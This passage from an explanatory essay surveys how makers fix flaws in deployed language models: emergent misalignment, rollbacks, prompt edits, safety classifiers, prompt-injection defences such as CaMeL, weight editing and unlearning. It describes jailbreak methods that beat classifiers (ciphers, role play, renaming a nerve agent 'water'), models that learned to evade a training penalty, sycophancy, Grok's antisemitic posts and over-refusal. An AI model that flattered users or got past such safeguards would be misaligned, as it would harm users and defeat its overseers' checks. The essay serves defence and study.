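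Other false statements involve no such trade-off. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a better model that reasons step by step, avoids the error and still answers the question by spelling the word out and counting one D.

### A broad flaw that a little training reversed

The strongest evidence that some flaws are separable comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave in many unrelated situations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned one version of the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and others on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked a version trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

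Although the flaw affects many subjects, one internal feature strongly influences it. The researchers found this feature by comparing the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. It responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that bad examples strengthen the malicious ones.

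Repairing the model took little training. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that 30 training steps on 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's rate of misaligned answers to 0%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5% after 35 steps.

The repair was less complete than it appears from these figures. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice had largely lost its general malicious behaviour, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the model trained on secure code.

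Wang and colleagues at OpenAI say their results do not show that light fine-tuning can reverse every kind of misbehaviour. Their case was easy because the flaw was recent, came from a short round of training, was easy to provoke, and was something nobody wanted. The researchers also had a good version of the model for comparison.

Later work supports the finding in other models but suggests there may be more than one cause. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They steered single features to make well-behaved models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and to bring misaligned models back to nearly normal. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that the fine-tuning that causes misalignment also weakens some features, and that strengthening these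 again restores good behaviour.

Suppressing a feature during training is less reliable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers penalised a model for using misalignment features while it trained on bad examples. By the second pass through the examples, the model had learned to get around the penalty. The paper's own method, which blocks the relevant patterns completely, still worked after a second pass.

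Good behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI supplemented a model's normal post-training with a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on dozens of tests unlike its training, including tests of deception and harmful advice, even when the added examples came from a single field. This suggests that a maker doesn't have to find and correct each instance of a broad flaw separately.

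### Signs that a flaw is separable

The most convincing evidence that a flaw can be separated from an ability is a model that has the ability without the flaw. DeepSeek-R1, for example, shows that a model can read text as tokens and still count letters. An earlier version of the same model can also provide this evidence, as it did when OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Failing to find such a model is much weaker evidence that the two are inseparable, because developers train their models in similar ways and may all have missed the same solution.

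Testers can also check whether the model has the information it needs. They show a knowledgeable person exactly what the model received and ask which requests or instructions the model should have acted on. If the person can tell, the model could be trained to make the same distinction. But when a defender and an attacker send identical requests, no one can tell them apart from the text, and training on those requests can only make the model more or less willing to answer both. The maker then has to get the information elsewhere, for instance by verifying who the user is. Prompt injection falls in between, because a person can often spot a suspicious instruction, but attackers will look for wording that both people and models accept.

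The flaw's history also helps. A flaw that appeared after a short, narrow round of training is a good candidate for reversal, especially if the model had the same abilities before that training. If the same attack triggers a flaw in models from many makers, the flaw probably comes from the training data or the task itself. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial images that fool one classifier often fool others because the classifiers have learned the same fragile patterns from their training data.

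Finally, testers can apply a proposed fix at several strengths and measure both the flaw and the ability they want to keep at each strength. If the flaw becomes rare before the ability suffers, the two are separable enough for practical purposes. If both decline together at every strength, that fix does not separate them, though another might. When this test and the flaw's history support different conclusions, the test should count for more. Hallucination, for example, arises in pretraining and affects models from every developer, but on SimpleQA the model that abstained more made far fewer errors and lost very few correct answers.

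## Quick fixes that leave the weights alone

A maker usually has to act on a flaw before anyone knows whether it is separable. Without training the model further, the maker can withdraw a feature, return to an earlier version, rewrite the system prompt, filter requests and answers, take away permissions, or redesign the product so that a stranger's text cannot trigger actions. These options are listed roughly from quickest to slowest.

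### Withdrawing a feature

A developer can switch off a feature, or a whole model, almost immediately and without diagnosing the flaw. This stops the flaw while the feature is off, but users lose everything else the feature did. The main danger is that the developer never makes a better repair.

Google's Photos app, released in May 2015, labelled the people and objects in users' pictures. A few months later Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, pointed out that it had labelled photographs of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised, stopped using the label and said it was working on longer-term fixes. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that one of those fixes had been to delete gorillas and some other primates from the app's vocabulary.

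The app still could not find gorillas in May 2023, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). A Google spokesman told the New York Times, whose article the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Two former employees said the training data had too few photographs of Black people. The obvious repair would be to add more, but Google apparently decided that even a rare repeat of the error would be worse than having no label.

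That appears to be the latest dated check. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated page, claims that the block was still there "nearly a decade later" but describes no test. Google has since introduced a Gemini-based photo search, and Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (March 2026) reported plans to let users switch back to the classic search more easily. The 2023 result may not apply to the current app.

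### Returning to an earlier version

In a rollback, the maker replaces the current weights with an older set. This needs no training, but it helps only if the older set lacks the flaw.

OpenAI began releasing an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed the system prompt late that night, which they say reduced much of the harm quickly, and began rolling back the update on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

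A rollback also undoes whatever was good in the update. The GPT-4o update included changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. If an update fixed one flaw and introduced another, rolling it back restores the first. The older version may also have a milder form of the flaw that prompted the rollback. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o only as "more balanced", and its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

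### Changing the system prompt

An operator can edit the system prompt in minutes, and the model receives the new version at the start of the next conversation. The edit costs almost nothing, although a new instruction can affect unrelated answers. The main weakness is that the model may follow the instruction only some of the time, or not at all.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, published a comparison of GPT-4o's system prompts before and after the first fix. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, and it had probably made the flattery worse. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the original prompt had unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote". But OpenAI did not treat the new prompt as a sufficient fix. It restored the earlier model, and its later explanation focused on training.

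xAI had a worse problem with Grok, its chatbot, which replies to posts on the social network X. On the night of 7 July 2025 a code change brought a set of old instructions back into use, and Grok went on to post antisemitic remarks and praise Hitler. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company then removed them, reworked the surrounding code and published the new prompt.

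The Decoder reports that the faulty prompt contained an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect statements and had led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI called the instruction outdated. But on 8 July Fortune (2025) had described similar wording as part of Grok's newest instructions, so it is unclear how accidental the change was.

Removing the instructions did not resolve the problems with Grok's politics. On 12 July Elon Musk, who runs xAI, complained that it was surprisingly hard to keep the bot away from both political extremes. In a post quoted by Maginative, he said he had spent several hours trying to fix this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the company's next foundation model to be much better. Musk gave no measurements, but prompt fixes commonly fail in the way he describes.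 Deleting a bad instruction removes the behaviour it caused, but any behaviour that comes from the weights remains, and a new instruction has to counteract it.

Because prompts are easy to edit, it is also easy to introduce flaws into them. In May 2025 someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. According to the company statement in VentureBeat, xAI responded by publishing its prompts so that outsiders could review every change. A change to other code caused the July failure less than two months later.

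### Filtering requests and answers

A developer can add a safeguard classifier without changing the model, but harmful requests are so rare on most services that even an accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in 50 is correct. If the developer reduces wrongful blocks to 0.05% of harmless requests, the classifier still blocks about 500 of them, and about one block in six is correct.

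Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. Blocking 5,000 people by mistake to stop 99 rude jokes would be absurd. If the 99 requests were serious attempts to make a nerve agent, most people would accept those mistakes and worry about the one request that got through.

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on such filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts explaining how to purify certain chemicals. The researchers had a language model without refusal training write requests and answers of each kind, then made more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

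They used the results to train two classifiers. One reads the request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and stops the response if the estimated danger passes a threshold. To cover a new danger, the maker edits the constitution and generates new training examples.

Some 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the first version for a reward of up to $15,000, and none found one jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable in a product.

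An improved version was much more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, in which the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

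Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system meant to block questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood 339 people for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water".

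### The 2026 successor

Codes and substitutions worked partly because neither classifier received the whole conversation. An answer about "water" looks harmless without the request that explains what "water" stands for. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the request. This took 50% more compute, so they added a first check that needs less compute and sent only suspicious conversations to the main classifier.

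In the final design, the first check is a linear probe, which uses learned weights to compute a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already produces while writing. For one open-weight model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier, and the final decision combines their scores.

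| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The extra computing required has clearly fallen, and Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% for one of its large models. Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, but that compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025. Compared with the older design in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

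The gain in security is less certain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final design, in about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours. At the older design's rate, they would have expected to find 3.7. If attempts are comparable and independent, there was still about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final design. No one in the paid programme found one for the third design in the table either, but expert testers outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

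The probe partly addresses an old complaint about filters, because it uses the main model's own calculations. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) argues that a filter has to be quick, so it runs on a weaker model than the one it protects, and attackers can hide instructions in puzzles that only the stronger model can solve. A filter as strong as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. But only a company with access to the main model's calculations can build a probe, so a business that rents its model over the internet generally cannot.

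### Retraining a filter on a new attack

When a new jailbreak appears, the maker can retrain the filter and leave the main model alone, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Rapid Response*. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each on other harmful subjects. They then fine-tuned a classifier on the imitations and harmless requests.

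The attacks' success rate, averaged over three models, fell more than 240-fold. It fell more than 15-fold for variants that the classifier had not seen, such as a request in Morse code when the training examples used other codes. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The average success rate across both kinds of test was 12% with the original examples alone and about 1.3% with all the imitations.

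Peng and colleagues also tried having a language model write text patterns to block, like those in older spam filters. These patterns stopped repeats of the known attacks almost as efficiently but did much worse on variants. A developer who needs a fix quickly might still use them for a day or two while a classifier trains.

These results are from 2024 and concern models that are now old. The researchers also wrote the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the attack until it got past the new filter. And because the approach requires the maker to notice the first successful attack, it may be good enough when an attacker needs weeks of help from the model, but not when a single answer is enough to do the damage.

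Anthropic deliberately left its classifiers unchanged throughout its public test, so the test did not measure this kind of response. The company says that on a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

### Taking away permissions

Because the model will sometimes be fooled, the remaining options limit the consequences. Red Hat cites Tim Kellogg's rule of thumb that no AI system should combine three risks: reading untrusted text, having access to sensitive data or systems, and being able to change things or send data out. An assistant that reads strangers' e-mail and the user's private files should therefore not be able to send anything, so the user would have to send the reply herself.

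If the product already has permission settings, an operator can make this change quickly. The change makes the product less convenient, considerably so if its selling point is that it acts by itself.

The rule fails when someone misjudges one of the three. For example, a company may treat its own document store as trusted until an outsider finds a way to put text into it. In EchoLeak, Microsoft had limited the addresses that a browser could contact, but one approved address would fetch any page on request. Broad permissions also give only crude control. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system may send e-mail, an injected instruction can make it send secrets in an e-mail that looks normal.

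### Redesigning the product

A more thorough approach is to rebuild the product so that untrusted text never reaches the part that decides what to do. In one design that Red Hat describes, a model without permissions reads the untrusted text and passes on only fixed types of data, with no free text. A second model, which can take actions, receives only that data, so an attacker can still send it a false date but not a sentence. However, developers have to design the data types for each product, and the second model sometimes fails because it lacks context.

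CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is more flexible. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to carry it out. Another model reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, but it cannot use tools. Ordinary code runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a policy before taking it.

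Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Monday's minutes to Ana, and an attacker has added "send a copy to me" to the minutes. In CaMeL, one model finishes writing the program for the task before any model reads the minutes, so the attacker's sentence cannot add a step. If the attacker instead changes Ana's address in a shared file, CaMeL's security policy can block the message because the address came from an untrusted source. None of this requires retraining, so a company can add CaMeL to a model it rents.

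Other researchers have rerun CaMeL and confirmed that it stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks with planted instructions. It also makes the system much less useful, though how much varies. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking it. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same completion rate. Both papers propose rival designs, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully.

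*AutoDojo* (2026), which introduces a test rather than a competing defence, compares CaMeL with using no defence. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 77.2% to 52.6% with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 89.5% to 38.6% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. With CaMeL in place, attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on either model.

One reason for the loss is that the first model has to write its program before any tool has returned data. An ordinary assistant can find the date in a calendar entry by reading it, but CaMeL's program has to specify in advance where the date will be, and the tool descriptions in AgentDojo don't include that information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed fuller descriptions to be reasonably useful, and describes writing them as a modest, one-time job.

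CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task. *CapLite* (2026) found that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task with small models, compared with 28,000 for an undefended system.

The policy checks provide much of the security. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded against one model with the checks off. In another test, the user asked the system to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the first model wrote a program that would carry out any instructions the file contained. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the system lost most of its usefulness.

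Defences that work by tracking where data came from cannot stop some attacks. If a user asks an assistant to pay whatever a bill says and an attacker has altered the bill, the payment is exactly what the user requested. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats such cases as a limit on every defence of this kind.

Newer designs reportedly offer a better trade-off between security and usefulness. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks, and *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that its system, Randori, achieves near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness. In both cases, the designers tested their own system. A redesign is also the slowest of these options, since developers have to write policies, document tools and rebuild how the product plans its work.

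### One change for every user

Fixes are easier to deliver to hosted models than to most software, because one change on the maker's servers reaches every user. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time of the flattery problem, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and OpenAI replaced the model for all of them in about a day. By contrast, tens of thousands of devices were still vulnerable to Heartbleed more than five years after the fix.

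But a bad change spreads just as fast. OpenAI's update reached users within two days and they could not decline it, whereas website owners who had never upgraded to the 2012 version of OpenSSL never had Heartbleed.

Changes that a provider makes centrally can also be hard to see from outside. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It also admitted that its release notes said too little about what had changed. A business that builds on a hosted model may learn of a change only when its own product behaves differently.

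A central change also misses some users. A new system prompt for ChatGPT doesn't reach companies that use the same model with their own prompts, and no change on the maker's servers affects weights that people have already downloaded. The maker may also have no effective fix to send. xAI could send a new prompt to every Grok user at once, but according to Musk, hours of rewriting had not produced one that worked.

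## Editing the weights directly

Model editing is the closest equivalent to a software patch. It makes a calculated change to selected weights, which is meant to alter one fact or behaviour and leave the rest as it was. It needs no new training run. Most research has been on editing facts, because testers can easily check whether the model's answer has changed.

### How ROME changes one fact

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). In one of their examples, the language model GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Suppose an engineer wants it to answer "Paris" instead.

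The engineer first has to find the right layer. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. To find out which of these parts recall facts, the researchers ran the model on each prompt in three ways:

1. They ran it normally and recorded its internal activity.
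2. They added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored the recorded activity at one token in one layer.

If the right answer becomes more likely in the third run, the restored activity matters for recalling the fact. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward parts contributed far more than the attention parts at that token.

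This tracing finds one place where an edit works, but Meng and colleagues suspect that any of the middle layers could store the fact. Users of ROME also don't normally trace each fact they change. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), ROME edits layer 6 of the model GPT-J by default, a choice based on averages. The paper reports "surprising differences" between locating facts and editing them.

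ROME then treats the last matrix of the feed-forward part, W, as a table of keys and values. The key k is the list of neuron values that the subject's name produces. The value v = Wk is what the layer passes on about that subject. To get the Space Needle's key, k\*, ROME averages these neuron values over short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a new value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

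Finally, ROME calculates the new matrix, Ŵ:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The term v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the engineer wants and the current one. C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from neuron patterns common to many other subjects. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a grid of numbers called a rank-one matrix.

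A layer with two neurons is enough to show the arithmetic. The first output number stands for Seattle and the second for Paris, and W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The Space Needle has the key (1, 1), and Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, has the key (1, 0). Both keys produce the output (1, 0), which means Seattle.

The engineer wants (0, 1) for the Space Needle, so the gap is (−1, 1). Suppose the key (1, 0) occurs four times in the sample text and (0, 1) once. C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which makes C⁻¹k\* = (¼, 1) and Λ = (−0.8, 0.8). The update adds (−0.2, −0.8) to the first row of W and (0.2, 0.8) to the second. The Space Needle's output is now (0, 1), or Paris. The market's output is now (0.8, 0.2), which is still mostly Seattle. Without C it would be (0.5, 0.5).

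In GPT-2 XL, the matrix that ROME edits has about 10 million weights, and the update slightly changes nearly all of them. A programmer could read the two checks added to fix Heartbleed and see what they did, but nobody can review a ROME update by reading it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that the update's rank-one form can still reveal which layers someone has edited.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. The edited model preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that figure to 40.4%.

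But an edit works in one direction only. A model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris may still name the Space Needle when asked about Seattle's famous landmark. It may also invent details consistent with the edit. When the researchers changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. They built ROME to study how models store facts, not as a practical method for large-scale use.

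### Consequences that do not follow

Changing one fact often requires changing others. If Lionel Messi joins a new team, he may also play in a different league and live in a different country. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models get such consequences right, using questions about facts one or two steps away from each edit. Each edit should have changed some answers but not others, such as who a person's mother is after an edit to his siblings. The test counted only edits that had worked and questions for which the model already had the necessary facts.

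Three editing methods, including ROME, had average scores between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Edits to well-known subjects were particularly hard to extend to related facts. On conclusions that follow logically from the edit, ROME scored 53.8% in GPT-J for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Users are probably most likely to notice errors about popular subjects.

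Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights. The edited model avoided answering in 45% of them, gave a new wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%, and repeated its old answer in only 20.5%.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. It scored 29 percentage points higher than the editing method ROME in LLaMA and more than 10 points higher in the larger GPT-NeoX. The gap may differ today, because these models are old and ROME did better in larger models.

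### Laboratory scores and ordinary questions

A model may get even the edited fact wrong in normal use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, edited in the correct answers one at a time using six methods, and asked the questions again. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier studies. ROME's rate was 58.5%, slightly below the 61.1% for FT-M, a simple fine-tuning method. The rate for GRACE, which stores edits in a module added to the model, was 1.2%.

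The earlier tests had made the task easier. Their questions used the same wording as the edit, and they gave credit for partly correct answers. They also fed the model the correct answer token by token, so one wrong token could not lead to more, and they cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one.

The old test cut off the model's answers, which hid many errors. After an edit meant to produce the answer "April 1st", a model replied that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which the old test would have marked as correct. Another edited model kept repeating the name of the physicist Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8b finish its answers, ROME's success rate fell from 78.3% to 55.6%.

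### Thousands of edits in one model

A maker that corrected errors as users reported them would soon make many edits to the same model. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in each of three models. On average, 40.5% of edits succeeded with the FT-M method and 9.3% with the other methods. Only 21.3% of answers to unrelated questions stayed the same on average. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can change many facts at once, did best when it made all its edits in a single batch, but even then its success rate was below 30%.

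*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that reduces the damage that accumulates over successive edits. The method collects the keys of the knowledge to protect in a matrix K₀, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. It then multiplies each update Δ by a matrix P, chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer returns the same values as before for every protected key.

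In the two-neuron example, protecting Pike Place Market's key, (1, 0), confines the whole change to the second neuron. The edit still moves the Space Needle to Paris, and the market's output stays at exactly (1, 0). But if the engineer also protects (0, 1), no update is possible. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so they have more room for edits, but it is still limited. To find any room, Fang and colleagues have to treat some very small numbers as zero, so the protection is only approximate in practice.

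After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% after the same number of edits with MEMIT. On questions about similar subjects, the model favored the correct answer 67.9% of the time after AlphaEdit's edits and 51.6% after MEMIT's. The unedited model had scored 89.5% on those questions, so even AlphaEdit made the model considerably less accurate on subjects similar to the edited ones.

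*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed these success rates and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives the share of cases in which each model preferred the new answer. Chance would produce about 50%.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
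| GPT2-XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

They could not explain why GPT-J recovered, and suggested it may be an error in the test. Llama-3-8B lost much of its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 after 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, it also became much worse at telling which requests to refuse.

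AlphaEdit hardly worked on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because their layers are built differently. The models that had scored so well after 2,000 edits wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this. The success rates did not reflect the incoherence because they only compare the probabilities of two answers.

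### Subtracting a behaviour

ROME and its successors need a subject to look up, such as the Space Needle. A habit such as flattery or abusive language has no such subject. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed a method that can change habits as well as skills. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on a task and subtracts the original weights from the new ones:

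τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original.

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the difference τ is called a task vector. The developer can then set the weights to θ + λτ, where λ controls the strength of the edit. A positive λ adds the skill, and a negative λ reduces it. If training on abusive comments raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, subtracting the full task vector (λ = −1) lowers that weight to 0.44.

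Ilharco and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Large. In samples of 1,000 texts written by the model, the toxic share fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8% of texts toxic. Training the model to get worse at predicting toxic comments reduced the toxic share to zero but also made the model useless, raising its perplexity above 10 billion.

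The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting too much can damage a model's general ability. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured this effect in image models, using task vectors transferred from other models. At half strength, subtraction lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the unwanted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two other tests. At full strength, the drops were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. Above full strength, all three scores fell together.

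Activation steering, which researchers have used to push models towards refusal, usually does not change the weights. At a chosen layer, the developer replaces the internal activity h with h + αv, where v is a fixed pattern and α sets its strength. Developers often find v by averaging the activity over prompts that produce a behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that do not. Because v is constant, a developer can also build it into the layer permanently.

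Steering is easy to undo by setting α to zero. It has side effects because concepts share neurons. In the earlier example of three concepts spread across two neurons, strengthening one by 1 weakens the signal for each of the others by ½. Similarly, steering towards refusal also makes the model refuse harmless requests more often.

### Knowledge removed or only hidden

Unlearning is training or editing meant to remove particular knowledge or skills. One common method minimises −L_forget + α · L_retain, where L_forget is the model's prediction error on text it should forget, L_retain is its error on text it should remember, and α sets how much L_retain counts. Another method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text and tries to preserve it on other text. After unlearning, the model does much worse on questions about the forgotten subject, but the knowledge may still be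 in the weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They used sets of facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the years of unconnected events. They made a model unlearn a whole set, retrained it on four-fifths of the facts, and asked it about the remaining fifth. The retraining could not have taught those answers, so a model that got them right must still have held them after unlearning.

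Models that had unlearned facts from pretraining were retrained on some of those facts and tested on the rest. With every unlearning method, they reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. In a control test, a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays got at most 31.2% of the held-back ones right in multiple-choice questions after the same retraining, little better than guessing. When a model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning just before unlearning, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. Tests that use invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

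Hidden knowledge can also return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that recovered forgotten material after fine-tuning on data that did not contain it. A customer who adapts a model to a new subject could therefore undo the maker's work without knowing. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which quantizing a model (storing its weights less precisely to save memory) brought back erased information.

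Newer unlearning methods resist retraining better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduced JensUn, which kept accuracy on the forgotten facts at 3% after further fine-tuning. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on some forgotten topics and asked about others. Accuracy was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that handles images and text. Retraining on 20% of the forgotten images raised its accuracy on them only from 29.3% to 30.6%. The developers of each method ran these tests themselves.

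*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes applying ordinary unlearning to a model, then training a new one from random weights to imitate its outputs. The new model was much harder to retrain on the unwanted material, probably because it copied the suppressed behaviour without the underlying knowledge. But this method requires training a whole model again, so it isn't much like a patch.

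Asking a model ordinary questions cannot show whether any of these methods has worked. *Compared to What?* (2026) compared models built to hide certain facts with models that had never learned them. A tester could tell the two kinds apart from their answers barely better than chance, and rewording the questions did not help. Measurements of the models' internal activity and of how quickly they relearned the facts did distinguish them, though not always reliably.

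The maker also has to decide what the model should forget. A songwriter may ask for a song to be removed, but quotations and near-copies of it may be scattered through trillions of tokens of training text. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that one method of choosing which text to unlearn suppressed the requested passages almost completely but also damaged content that nobody had asked to remove.

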